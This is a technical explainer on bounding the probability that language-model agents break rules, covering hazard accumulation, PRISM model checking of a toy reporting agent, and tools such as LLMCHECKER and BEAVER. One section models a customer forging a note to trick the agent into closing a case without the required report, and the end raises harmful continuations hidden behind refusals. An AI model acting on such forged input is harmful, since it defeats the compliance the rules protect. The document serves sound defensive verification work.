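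### How risk accumulates over steps

A small risk per step can become a large risk over a whole run. If each step has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, regardless of what happened earlier, the probability of no violation in k steps is 0.99ᵏ. This is 0.951 after 5 steps and 0.605 after 50, and it falls below one half at 69. To stay within δ = 0.01 over 50 steps, the risk per step could be at most about 0.02%.

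More generally, let hᵢ be the probability that step i breaks the rule, given that no earlier step did. The probability of no violation in k steps is then

(1 − h₁) · (1 − h₂) · … · (1 − hₖ)

This holds exactly, even if what happens at one step affects the next. Statisticians call hᵢ the hazard, and 0.99ᵏ is the special case in which the hazard is always 0.01.

The reporting agent's hazard is 0.02 on the first call but only about 0.0016 on the second, because by then it has usually filed and can no longer commit a violation. The probability of no violation after 50 calls is still 0.978. Assuming a constant hazard of 0.02 would give 0.98^50, or about 0.364.

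Measurements on real agents also depart from a constant hazard, in both directions. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) compared agents' success on chains of tasks with their success on each task alone. gpt-5.5 succeeded on 94.9% of single tasks on average, which predicts about 35% success on a chain of 20 if failures are independent, but it completed 72.7% of such chains. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because a chain can pass without passing every intermediate check that applies to the single tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes the rest to genuine competence.

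*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found the opposite for one model. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% for tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2% of them. The more likely reason seems to be that the longer tasks were also harder from the start. Another model in the same study, GLM-4.5 Air, failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of short tasks but in 25% of very long ones. The paper instead attributes the shortfall to agents' tendency to persist in an error once they have made one, but if errors cluster in the same runs, more of the other runs are free of errors, which should push success above the prediction.

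It is hard to tell whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that a constant hazard might explain how success falls with task length, in which case doubling the length squares the probability of success. He later concluded that the hazard probably declines during a task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) shows that curves of success against task length can't establish a decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve.

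For example, suppose half of all tasks have a hazard of 0.5% per step and the other half 5%. The average hazard among tasks still running falls from 2.75% to about 0.9% after 50 steps, because most of the higher-hazard tasks have failed by then. Each task's own hazard stays the same, so the lower average is no reason to supervise any task less in its late steps.

Zhao's solution is to run each task more than once. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of a task should both succeed about as often as one run of a task twice as long, even if some tasks are harder than others. If the hazard rises, two short runs should both succeed more often than one long run does. Zhao applied a test of this kind to data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In an earlier release of the data, the results for five frontier models suggested a rising hazard, but in a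 later release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Zhao adds that the apparent rise might only mean that human time is a poor measure of difficulty.

All of these studies count failed tasks. An agent can break a rule while completing a task, or fail without breaking any, so the studies don't show how the risk of a violation develops. But they are reason enough not to estimate δ for a long run by multiplying an average risk per step.

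Multiplying per-step compliance probabilities gives a valid guarantee if the product uses the worst case instead of the average. If the chance of a violation at the next step is at most h in every state the agent can reach, compliance over k steps is at least (1 − h)ᵏ, even if the steps are not independent. This guarantee is often too weak to be useful. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts from such a bound for conversations and replaces it with a more detailed one, because the simple bound shrinks exponentially with the number of turns. A Markov chain can also address this weakness, since each state can have its own risk.

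### How risk accumulates over cases and rules

The bound δ applies to a single run. With δ = 0.01 and 1,000 cases a day, there could be up to 10 violations a day on average, or 2,500 in a year of 250 working days. If each case has a violation probability of exactly δ and the cases are independent, the chance of a day without any violation is about 0.00004. Raising that chance to 99% would require a δ of about 0.00001.

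If the cases are not independent, the expected number of violations is the same, but the violations may be concentrated on a few days. An agent that breaks the rule in 10 cases every day and an agent that breaks it in all 1,000 cases on one day out of a hundred both average 10 violations a day. The second pattern could occur if a faulty tool occasionally gives the agent wrong data. A bank may be able to correct 10 missing reports by hand every evening, but not 1,000.

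Allowances for separate rules also add up. An agent that satisfies each of 20 rules with probability 0.99 can break at least one of them in anywhere from 1% of runs, if the violations always coincide, to 20%, if they never do. To find the probability that the agent follows every rule, an operator can join the rules with "and" and check them as a single property.

Whether a given δ is acceptable depends on how serious a violation is. An operator might tolerate ten badly formatted reports a day but not ten disclosures to suspects. The definition leaves the choice of δ to the operator.

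### The five levels and the status of the proposal

The scale on which Tuan and Sanyal rank the check second has five levels, and rigour and cost both increase from one level to the next:

| Level | Method | What it offers | Their comparison with existing practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Simulation | Statistical coverage | Software testing |
| V2 | Probabilistic bounded model checking | Probabilistic bounds | Statistical model checking |
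| V3 | Runtime monitor | Enforcement of rules during operation | Runtime verification |
| V4 | Bounded model checking | Proof for bounded runs | Bounded model checking |
| V5 | Theorem proving | Proof for runs of any length | Formal verification |

They suggest that companies start with simulation and move selected safety-critical rules up to V2 or V3. They warn that V4 and V5 may be computationally intractable for agents with many states.

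The order is questionable because the levels differ in more than rigour. A V2 result covers most of the probability, whereas a V4 result covers every run. V1 and V2 can support the same claim with different evidence, since a large enough random sample of runs also bounds the probability of a violation. V3 is monitoring during deployment, though the scale is meant to describe rigour before deployment. A monitor can stop a violation in progress, but having one doesn't let the operator predict how often it will have to.

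Tuan and Sanyal's proposed deployment certificate uses a simpler number, the share of test scenarios that the agent passes. The system approves the agent at 95% or more, requires human review between 80% and 95%, and rejects the agent below 80%. A pass rate of 95% doesn't correspond to δ = 0.05, because the scenarios come from a list of regulations and attacks and don't occur with the same frequencies as real cases. The certificate also gives no confidence error for the rate. They call the thresholds illustrative and report that no agent in their pilot reached 95%.

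The paper's experiments compare ways of generating test scenarios and leave the probabilistic check to future work. When a language model received a structured description of the industry and its regulations, its scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% when it combined invented user types with scenario categories. The structured description's advantage over two other methods, including a plain prompt, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

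Tuan's company, FAOSX.AI, stands to gain if regulators accept certificates like these. According to the paper, the company's platform will support compliance with Vietnam's AI law once a grace period for financial services ends in September 2027. The paper states that Tuan's role did not influence the study, and Sanyal declares no conflict of interest.

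## How PRISM computes the probability of a bounded property

PRISM can compute all three compliance figures for the reporting agent from a model file and a properties file, each a few lines long. For small k, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. PRISM needs little computation even for large k because it works through the model's states instead of its runs.

### The model and the queries

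The PRISM model of the reporting agent can stay almost as it was. It only becomes easier to adjust if named constants, defined above the module, replace the fixed probabilities in the command for `s=0`:

```
const double p_file = 0.90;
const double p_close = 0.02;

[] s=0 -> p_file:(s'=1) + p_close:(s'=2) + (1-p_file-p_close):(s'=0);
```

An operator can leave out a constant's value and supply it, or a range of values, when starting PRISM. A larger model could have more modules for the user and the database. Each module can read the others' variables but change only its own.

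PRISM catches some mistakes in the file. It reports an error if the probabilities in a command don't sum to 1. According to the PRISM manual, if the modeller forgets the command that keeps a finished agent in place, PRISM adds the missing loops and prints a warning, because states without a successor sometimes come from modelling errors. But if the line `dtmc` is missing, PRISM treats the model as an MDP.

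The properties file contains the queries:

```
const int k;

P=? [ F<=k "filed" ];
P=? [ G<=k !"closed" ];
P=? [ F<=k "filed" ] / P=? [ F<=k ("filed" | "closed") ];
```

These three properties compute, in order, the probabilities of "filed by step k", "no violation so far" and "filed, given finished". The quotient is a conditional probability because every run that files within k calls also finishes within k calls. The command `prism agent.prism agent.props -const k=1:20` evaluates all three for every k from 1 to 20, so the operator can see at which k a probability crosses the required 1 − δ.

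In PRISM, a step is one transition of the model, which in this model is a tool call. If a modeller instead writes the user's message and the agent's reply as two successive transitions, one turn takes two steps, and a horizon of ten turns requires k = 20.

### The calculation, round by round

Let xⱼ(s) be the probability of reaching a target state from state s within j steps. For "filed by step k", the target is "filed". With no steps left, only the target itself counts, so x₀ is 1 for target states and 0 for all others. Each further round computes

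- xⱼ(s) = 1 if s is a target state,
- xⱼ(s) = 0 if s is a failed state,
- xⱼ(s) = Σ T(s, s′) · xⱼ₋₁(s′) otherwise, where the sum runs over all next states s′.

After k rounds, the value for the starting state is the probability of reaching the target within k steps. The formula holds because a run reaches the target within j steps if and only if, after its first step, it reaches the target within the remaining j − 1. The formula relies on the Markov assumption, because xⱼ₋₁(s′) must not depend on how the agent reached s′.

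A failed state is one where the property can no longer come true. For `F "filed"`, the failed state is "closed". For a rule such as `!access U authenticated`, a failed state is any state where the agent has opened the data before the customer authenticated. Such a state must get the value 0 even if the customer can still authenticate later.

For the reporting agent, three rounds look like this:

| Round | Review | Filed | Closed |
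|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 · 1 + 0.08 · 0 + 0.02 · 0 = 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 · 1 + 0.08 · 0.90 + 0.02 · 0 = 0.972 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 · 1 + 0.08 · 0.972 + 0.02 · 0 = 0.97776 | 1 | 0 |

The probability of filing within three calls is therefore 0.97776. For "no violation so far", the same procedure with "closed" as the target gives 0.02, 0.0216 and 0.021728 after one, two and three calls. Subtracting the last value from 1 gives 0.978272. For "filed, given finished", both "filed" and "closed" are targets in the denominator, and the quotient is also about 0.9783.

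If target and failed states lead only to themselves, as they do here, the program multiplies the transition matrix by the column of values from the previous round in each round. Otherwise it has to hold the values of those states fixed.

Each round uses every transition once, so k rounds take k multiplications per transition. A model with 100,000 states, ten transitions from each and k = 1,000 needs a billion multiplications, which take a laptop seconds. PRISM computes the probability numerically. Unlike a SAT-based model checker, it doesn't build a formula with k copies of the transition relation or search for individual violating runs. The number of runs doesn't affect the amount of computation, because all runs in the same state with the same number of steps left share one value.

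The rounds also produce a value for every state. PRISM normally reports only the starting state's value, but a filter can use the others. For example, `filter(max, P=? [ F<=1 "closed" ], !"closed")` returns the largest probability of breaking the rule on the next step, over all states where the agent hasn't yet broken it. This is the worst-case risk h in the bound (1 − h)ᵏ, and for the reporting agent it is 0.02.

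### Why a step bound makes the answer more reliable

Without a step bound, PRISM usually has to test after each round whether to stop. By default, it stops when the values change by less than one part in a million from one round to the next, but this doesn't guarantee that they are close to the answer.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability 0.0005 on each call, finishes safely with probability 0.0005, and otherwise carries on. The probability that it ever breaks the rule is 0.5. Value iteration, PRISM's default method for MDPs, would stop after about 6,900 rounds with an estimate of 0.4995. The error is 0.0005, several hundred times the stopping threshold.

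PRISM offers a remedy called interval iteration, which tightens a lower and an upper bound on the answer until they are close together. A step-bounded query doesn't need it, because the calculation ends after exactly k rounds. The remaining error comes from floating-point rounding, which is far too small to matter for δ = 0.01 unless the result lies almost exactly on the threshold.

### When the user's behaviour is open

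In an MDP, the calculation also has to pick an action in each round. Parker (2025), in *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty*, gives the equation for the maximum probability of reaching a target without a step bound. The bounded version applies the same equation k times:

xⱼ(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · xⱼ₋₁(s′)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. Target states keep the value 1, and failed states keep the value 0. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lowest probability.

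Suppose the reporting agent deals with a customer who wants to avoid the report. Whenever the case is in review, the customer can either ask about progress or submit a forged note saying that the report is already on file. If the customer asks, the agent behaves as before. If the customer submits the note, the agent uses its next call to file the report with probability 0.90 or mark the case as already reported with probability 0.10. On the call after that, the agent closes a marked case with probability 0.50 or returns it to review with probability 0.50. These numbers are also invented.

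```
mdp

module agent
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 = review, 1 = filed, 2 = closed, 3 = marked
  [ask]    s=0 -> 0.90:(s'=1) + 0.08:(s'=0) + 0.02:(s'=2);
  [forge]  s=0 -> 0.90:(s'=1) + 0.10:(s'=3);
  []       s=3 -> 0.50:(s'=2) + 0.50:(s'=0);
  []       s=1 | s=2 -> (s'=s);
endmodule

label "closed" = (s=2);
```

The names in square brackets identify the customer's options. Both commands apply when s = 0, and the model gives no probability for either. The query `Pmax=? [ F<=3 "closed" ]` returns the highest probability that the agent closes the case without a report within three calls:

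| Calls left | Value if the customer asks | Value if the customer forges | Maximum in review | Value for a marked case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.02 + 0.08 · 0.02 = 0.0216 | 0.10 · 0.50 = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.02 + 0.08 · 0.05 = 0.024 | 0.10 · 0.51 = 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.525 |

With δ = 0.025, the agent would pass if customers only asked about progress, because the violation probability would be about 0.0217. With the forged note available, the maximum violation probability is 0.051, so the agent fails.

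The most harmful customer forges a note while at least two calls remain. When one call is left, the customer just asks, because a forged note would come too late to have an effect. The best action depends on the number of remaining steps as well as on the state, so the strategy that PRISM exports for a step-bounded property includes a memory value. The operator can use this value to see how the attack changes as the deadline approaches.

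The result 0.051 holds for every strategy the customer can use in the model, including choosing messages at random. Random choice gives an average of the values in a row of the table, and an average can't exceed the larger value. PRISM makes only 20 comparisons to get this result, without listing the strategies. With 20 calls and two messages, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to assign a message to each number of remaining calls.

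However, the guarantee doesn't cover a third kind of message that the modeller left out, or a forgery that the agent believes more than 10% of the time. The maximum can also be too high, because an MDP policy can depend on the full state of the model, while a real customer sees only the agent's replies. PRISM can analyse partially observable MDPs, which limit the information a policy can use, but its manual doesn't list step-bounded queries for them, so the modeller would have to add a step counter to the model.

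The minimum probability for three calls is 0.0216, slightly below the 0.0217 for a customer who always asks. A customer attains this minimum by asking twice and then submitting a forged note on the last call, because any resulting violation would come after the horizon. The minimum is correct if the agent stops after three calls, but it can also be misleading if the agent can continue, because the customer with the lowest probability has just attacked the agent.

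Two mistakes are easy to make when a model has open choices. The first is to declare the model as `dtmc`. According to PRISM's language reference, the program then selects each applicable command with equal probability and displays a warning when the commands belong to the same module. The example would give about 0.037, the result for a customer who tosses a coin before each message. The second mistake is to compute a conditional probability by dividing one maximum by another. For k = 2, the highest probability of closing without a report is 0.05 and the highest probability of finishing is 0.9936, so the quotient is 0.0503. But the first maximum requires a customer who forges and the second a customer who asks. If the customer forges first, the agent finishes with probability 0.95, so the true conditional probability is 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.0526, and the quotient understates the risk.

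If the model also leaves the agent's own actions open, Pmax is calculated as if the agent were cooperating with the attacker to make harm as likely as possible. To find the agent's best behaviour against the worst customer, a developer needs a stochastic game, in which the calculation takes a maximum in one player's states and a minimum in the other's. Parker describes this method, and the PRISM-games extension implements it.

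### How large the model can be

Each state of a model is a combination of the values of its variables, so the number of states grows quickly as variables are added. An agent with ten phases of work, five yes/no facts and a counter for up to 1,000 steps has at most 10 · 2⁵ · 1,000 = 320,000 states. Eight more yes/no facts raise the maximum to about 82 million.

PRISM can store the model explicitly, as a list of states and transitions, or symbolically, as a decision diagram that stores repeated parts only once. For probabilities it uses multi-terminal binary decision diagrams (MTBDDs), in which the end points are numbers instead of true and false. The PRISM manual describes four engines that differ mainly in how they store the data:

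| Engine | Storage | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid (default) | Combination of decision diagrams and explicit data | About 10⁷ to 10⁸ states on a typical PC |
| Sparse | Matrix of the non-zero transitions, built with the help of decision diagrams | About a tenth of the hybrid engine's limit, usually faster |
| MTBDD | Decision diagrams throughout | Extremely large models with a regular structure |
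| Explicit | Lists of states and transitions throughout | Relatively small models, including those where few of the possible states are reachable |

The main limit on the hybrid engine is the memory needed to store the values xⱼ(s). Each value takes eight bytes, so one column for 10⁷ states needs roughly 75 MB, and the calculation keeps two to four such columns.

The MTBDD engine performs poorly when a model contains many different probabilities. This is likely to affect models of language-model agents, because probabilities estimated from logs or from a language model's output are rarely equal. *Advances in Symbolic Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM* (Klein, Baier and colleagues, 2016) points out that the order of the variables also matters a great deal for decision diagrams, and describes an extension to PRISM that reorders them automatically. For an agent model with thousands of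 states and irregular probabilities, the explicit or sparse engine is probably the better choice, and variable order matters much less.

According to PRISM's website, the current version is 4.11, first released on 9 October 2026. It improves strategy generation and extends support for rewards, which PRISM uses to compute expected totals such as the average number of tool calls within k steps. Version 4.8, from July 2023, introduced models that use probability ranges instead of exact probabilities, which are useful when the probabilities are estimates.

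PRISM 4.10, from January 2026, added the Unified Markov Binary format, according to PRISM's news page. A file in this format contains every state, action and probability of a model, so a program that derives an agent's model from logs can write the model directly to a file instead of generating PRISM code. According to pmc-tools' *The Unified Model Binary Format*, many other probabilistic model checkers are compatible with the format, which makes it easier to check a result with a second program.

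### Searching for sets of runs

*Symbolic Approximation of the Bounded Reachability Probability in Large Markov Chains* (Rabe, Wintersteiger and colleagues, 2014) stays closer to classical bounded model checking and uses an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to numbers and other kinds of data. In their encoding, a random number between 0 and 1 determines which branch the system takes at each step, so a run of k steps corresponds to k numbers, or a point in a k-dimensional cube.

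The solver looks for boxes in this cube whose points all lead to the target. The volume of a box equals the total probability of the runs in it. For the reporting agent, let numbers up to 0.90 mean that it files, numbers from 0.90 to 0.92 that it closes without a report, and larger numbers that it reviews again. With k = 3, these boxes contain the violating runs:

| First number | Second number | Third number | Volume |
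|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.92 | any | any | 0.02 |
| 0.92 to 1 | 0.90 to 0.92 | any | 0.08 · 0.02 = 0.0016 |
| 0.92 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.08² · 0.02 = 0.000128 |

The volumes add up to 0.021728, which matches the matrix calculation. The search can stop earlier, because the boxes found so far always give a valid lower bound. With δ = 0.01, the box with volume 0.02 is enough to show that the agent fails.

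To make the search practical, Rabe and colleagues replace the numbers between 0 and 1 with h-bit integers. This lowers the result by less than k · (m − 1) / 2ʰ, where k is the number of steps and m is the largest number of branches in any command. For 20 steps, three branches and 16 bits, the error is less than about 0.0006.

pZ3's developers compared it with PRISM on six protocols from PRISM's benchmark collection, giving each tool 2 GB of memory and two hours per problem. PRISM was clearly better on small and medium-sized models, but pZ3 solved many large ones on which PRISM ran out of time or memory, including models of a self-stabilisation protocol with over 10¹² reachable states. They tested only PRISM's MTBDD engine, so the comparison doesn't show how its other engines would have done on the medium-sized models. An explicit list of 10¹² states would not have fit into 2 GB.

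This method is better at showing that an agent fails than that it passes. The solver has to find violating runs with a total probability above δ to show a failure, but compliant runs with a total probability of at least 1 − δ to show a pass, which is 0.99 for δ = 0.01. pZ3 found 99% of the probability in acceptable time for a leader election protocol, but only a fraction of it for some other models. For an abstract agent model that fits into memory, PRISM's matrix calculation is simpler and gives the full probability.

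Related research produces counterexamples. Refuting a claim that the probability of a violation is at most δ generally requires a set of violating runs whose total probability exceeds δ. Han, Katoen and Damman published work on such counterexamples in 2009, and Wimmer, Braitling and Becker generated them with bounded model checking the same year. According to Rabe and colleagues, most solver-based methods find one path at a time and add up the probabilities, and some combine paths that differ only in how often they repeat a cycle. Rabe and colleagues' search for boxes worked better on the leader election protocol, but listing paths seemed considerably faster on a protocol for anonymous web browsing.

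A counterexample needs more runs when the true probability is only slightly above δ. The reporting agent has a probability of 0.021728 of closing without a report within three calls. If δ is 0.01, the run that closes on the first call is enough to refute the claim. If δ is 0.021, the counterexample also needs the run that reviews once before closing, and if δ is 0.0217, it needs all three violating runs.

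PRISM can return a single path for a question without probabilities, such as `E [ F "closed" ]`, which is true if at least one run closes the case without a report. A list of violating runs with their probabilities is more useful to the developer. In this example, the list would show that closing on the first call accounts for 92% of the probability of a violation within three calls, so that is the behaviour to fix first.

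## Building the model by querying the language model

PRISM needs a probability for every transition, and so far the reporting agent's probabilities have been invented. A developer with access to the language model can obtain real ones by querying it. One approach builds a Markov chain, token by token, from the texts the language model could produce. The other starts from a model of the agent's environment and queries the language model for an action in each state that the agent can reach. Researchers have built tools for both, but only for short texts and small artificial environments.

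### The text as the state

If a state consists of the prompt and all tokens so far, text generation is exactly a Markov chain. Each transition adds one token, with the probability that the language model assigns to that token.

This chain needs no abstraction, but it is enormous. PRISM's calculation takes little compute when many runs pass through the same state, because they share the value computed for it. In this chain, each text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so the chain is a tree with at least as many states as runs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², possible texts of five tokens (about four words).

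Most of these texts are extremely unlikely. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) used 153 prompts to measure how much probability falls on the most likely tokens. For Google's Gemma models, the top three tokens together had a probability of over 90% on average, while Llama 2's probability was spread more widely. Their tool, LLMCHECKER, therefore builds only the likely part of the tree.

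### How LLMCHECKER builds the chain

The user supplies a start text, a maximum number of tokens L, a retained share α and a width cap w (which the paper calls k). For the start text and then for every new text, LLMCHECKER

- obtains the probabilities of all next tokens from the language model,
- keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches α, but never more than w tokens,
- creates a new state for each kept token,
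- sends the remaining probability to a leftover state, where the run stops.

This continues until the texts are L tokens long.

Each state in the resulting file consists of the number of tokens so far, an identification number and a score, but not the text itself. A separate program computes the score from the text. The score can be a count of gendered words, a sentiment rating or a measure of similarity to a protected passage. The identification number distinguishes different texts with the same score. LLMCHECKER writes the chain in PRISM's language and passes it to Storm with a PCTL query. The query needs no step bound because every run ends after at most L tokens.

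Suppose the reporting agent is about to write a tool call, and every call has two tokens. The first token is "file" with probability 0.70, "close" with 0.15, "review" with 0.10 and something else with 0.05. With α = 0.8, the tool keeps "file" and "close". After "file" it keeps "_report" (0.90), and after "close" it keeps "_case" (0.60) and "_draft" (0.30). These numbers are again invented. In a simplified form, the file looks like this:

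```
dtmc

module text
  id : [0..8] init 0;
  [] id=0 -> 0.70:(id'=1) + 0.15:(id'=2) + 0.15:(id'=3);  // file, close
  [] id=1 -> 0.90:(id'=4) + 0.10:(id'=5);                 // file_report
  [] id=2 -> 0.60:(id'=6) + 0.30:(id'=7) + 0.10:(id'=8);  // close_case, close_draft
  [] id>2 -> (id'=id);
endmodule

label "close_case" = (id=6);
label "leftover" = (id=3 | id=5 | id=8);
```

The query `P=? [ F "close_case" ]` returns 0.15 · 0.60 = 0.09. The query `P=? [ F "leftover" ]` returns 0.15 + 0.07 + 0.015 = 0.235, which is the total probability of the texts that the tool didn't examine. Some of these texts may also close the case, so the true probability of closing it lies between 0.09 and 0.325.

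### What the experiments found

Gross and colleagues tested five text-generating models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and the older model BERT, all at temperature 1. They chose short start texts likely to provoke problems. "The player won because" tests for gender bias, the opening words of *Lolita* test for copyright violations, "The exam was" tests for sentiment and "Our story" for readability. A selection of their results:

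| Property | Model | α | w | L | States | Total time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male-gendered text | Gemma-2B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 16,913 | 45 min | 0.0020 |
| Male-gendered text | Llama-2-7b | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 188,108 | 9.2 h | 0.0003 |
| Male-gendered text | Genstruct-7B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 28,528 | 55 min | 0.0224 |
| Male-gendered text | Mistral-7B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 255,085 | 13.3 h | 0.0365 |
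| Close to the original of *Lolita* | Gemma-2B | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1,843 | 1.5 min | 0.06 |
| Close to the original of *Lolita* | Gemma-7B | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1,823 | 2.3 min | 0.33 |
| Positive sentiment | Gemma-7B | 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 185 | 11 s | 0.10 |
| Positive sentiment | Llama-2-7b | 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 690 | 2 min | 0.01 |
| Always readable | Gemma-2B | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 3,906 | 1 min | 0.0158 |
| Always readable | Llama-2-7b | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 20,953 | 31 min | 0.0000 |

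For Mistral-7B, Storm took almost seven of the 13.3 hours to build and check the chain. The numerical calculation for 255,085 states should take seconds at most, so Storm probably spent most of that time reading a file with a separate command for each text. A format that lists states and transitions directly, such as Unified Markov Binary, would probably avoid this delay.

Male-gendered texts had a higher probability than female-gendered ones in all four models in the table. For BERT and Gemma-7B, both probabilities were 0.0000, but this isn't evidence that the models are unbiased, because their chains had only 11 and 94 states and Gross and colleagues say that they produced no useful output for this start text. Gross and colleagues also write that Llama-2-7b mostly completed "The exam was" with negative sentiment, but they report a probability of 0.01 for clearly positive texts and 0.003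 for clearly negative ones.

In a further test, they replaced "player" with a synonym, using α = 0.95, w = 9 and L = 3. "Athlete" and "champ" were much more likely to lead to male-gendered text than "contestant" and "jock". So a result for one prompt doesn't carry over to another with nearly the same meaning. This is a serious restriction for agents, whose context changes with every customer and tool result.

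### What an "exact" result covers

The results that Gross and colleagues call exact are exact only for the truncated chain. The language model can also produce the texts that ended up in leftover states, so for a query of the form "eventually p", the reported probability is only a lower bound for the language model.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) use the same truncation in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* and calculate the minimum share of the probability it retains. If the kept tokens reach the share α at every step, the kept texts of L tokens retain at least α^L. This guarantee no longer holds if the width cap cuts any list of tokens short. The tests for gendered text use α = 0.8 and L = 5, which guarantees 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so up to two thirds of the probability may be missing, and more if the cap took effect. The readability test uses α = 0.6 and L = 10, which guarantees only 0.6%.

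The missing texts matter in the results for Gemma-2B. The reported probability of a male-gendered text is 0.004 with L = 2, α = 0.9 and w = 9, but 0.0020 with L = 5, α = 0.8 and w = 15. The longer horizon can't lower this probability, because a text that becomes male-gendered within two tokens has also done so within five, and the wider cap can't lower it because it only adds texts. The lower α must therefore have removed texts that account for at least half of the probability. With L = 2, α = 0.9 and practically no cap (w = 32,000), the result was 0.005, so the true value for five tokens is at least about 0.005, or two and a half times the reported one. Gross and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, which is inferred here by comparing rows in their table.

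Comparisons between models need the same caution. Gemma-7B reproduced the *Lolita* passage with a probability of at least 0.33, and Gemma-2B with at least 0.06. If the cap never took effect, up to 0.41 is missing from each, so Gemma-2B's true probability could be as high as 0.47. Gemma-7B may well be more likely to copy the text, but these numbers don't prove it. A query for the probability of the leftover states would show how much is missing, but the paper doesn't report it.

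The tool seems to generate one token more than stated, judging by the state counts. With α = 1 and w = 9, every text has nine successors and a leftover state, so a tree two tokens deep has 101 states. The paper reports 911 states for L = 2, which is the number for a depth of three. If the tool does generate an extra token, the share guaranteed for the gender tests with L = 5 falls from 0.33 to 0.26. The argument about Gemma-2B still holds, because adding one token to each horizon doesn't change which is longer.

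Truncation introduces no error if the deployed program itself truncates the distribution with the same α and w. The developer can then divide each kept probability by the sum of the kept ones, which removes the leftover states. In the two-token example, the probability of closing the case becomes (0.15 / 0.85) · (0.60 / 0.90) = 0.118, which is exact for the truncated agent, up to rounding. Gross and colleagues considered rescaling the probabilities but decided to keep the language model's original ones.

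Without such a match, the retained share α must be very high to show that an agent passes. If δ = 0.01, the leftover states can have a total probability of at most 0.01, even if none of the examined texts breaks the rule. To guarantee this, α must be about 0.998 for five tokens, 0.9995 for a 20-token tool call, and 0.9999 for a run of five such calls. Each increase in α adds many unlikely tokens at every step, so the tree quickly becomes too large.

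### Bounds from above and below

LLMCHECKER applies the same cut to every text, however unlikely. It can keep fifteen successors of a text with a probability of one in a million while dropping a first token with a probability of 0.05. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead always expands the most likely unfinished text. It tracks the total probability of three groups: complete texts that satisfy the rule, complete texts that break it, and texts that are still undecided. The probability of the first group is a lower bound on the probability of compliance, and adding the probability of the undecided texts gives an upper bound.

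They illustrate the method with a model that answers a request to list all files, including hidden ones, with a command for the computer. The rule forbids any answer that contains `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) or the name of the password file. At the start, the bounds are 0 and 1. They change whenever the program finishes a text:

| Finished text | Its probability | Verdict | Lower bound | Upper bound |
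|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | satisfies | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| `ls` | 0.18 | satisfies | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | satisfies | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | breaks | 0.58 | 0.91 |

The program stops after eight queries to the language model, when every undecided text has a probability of at most 0.08, the tolerance set for this example. The undecided texts still have a total probability of 0.33, so a low tolerance for each text doesn't guarantee a narrow interval.

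For a prohibition, the program can count a whole branch as a violation without expanding it once the answer contains `rm`, because nothing that follows can undo the violation. In the example, this lowers the upper bound to 0.83 and saves three queries. Nazeri and colleagues rely on the same fact in their search for harmful answers. Their lower bound is valid whichever texts the search explores, although a poor search makes it weaker.

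Wadhwa and colleagues prove that expanding the most likely text first reaches any given tolerance with the fewest queries among methods that expand one text per query and have no other information about the model. An operator can compare their bounds directly with 1 − δ. The agent passes if the lower bound is at least 1 − δ and fails if the upper bound is below 1 − δ. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

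In the current version of the paper, they tested five openly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for toxic text and insecure code, using 300 prompts per task and answers of up to 32 tokens. Their threshold of 0.9 corresponds to δ = 0.1. On toxicity, Gemma-3-12B failed on 281 prompts and passed on one, with 18 left undecided, while Qwen3-4B failed on 54 and passed on 142. On code, between 120 and 161 prompts per model remained undecided. Checking one prompt took about two minutes. These are good results for a method without a confidence error, but even with the lenient requirement of δ = 0.1, it left about half of the code prompts undecided.

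The paper compares BEAVER with a program that draws random answers. BEAVER found 7.6 times as many failing prompts on toxicity and 1.2 times as many on code, with fewer queries. But the sampling program adds up the probabilities of the different answers it draws and ignores how often good and bad answers occur. An ordinary statistical test uses that frequency and would decide many more prompts, though its results would hold only at a given confidence level. The comparison therefore shows that BEAVER is better for getting bounds that hold with certainty, but not that sampling is worse in general.

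Wadhwa and colleagues also implemented Nazeri and colleagues' method and report that it found fewer failing prompts than BEAVER and no passing ones. The lack of passing prompts is expected, because the method gives only a lower bound on harm.

BEAVER has several limits that matter for agents. It needs the model's token probabilities, so it works for openly available models and for developers checking their own, but not for customers who use a model over the internet. The experiments cover only temperature 1. If an answer reaches the maximum length, BEAVER checks it as it stands, so a violation that would have come in the next sentence doesn't count. The number of texts above a given tolerance grows with the length of the answer. Thirty-two tokens are enough for a short tool call but not for a whole agent run.

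### Likely harmful continuations behind a refusal

A fixed prompt and a short text are enough to answer some safety questions. Kapoor and colleagues study models that refuse a harmful request when the program always picks the most likely token. They ask how much probability these models assign to other continuations that a judge would consider harmful.

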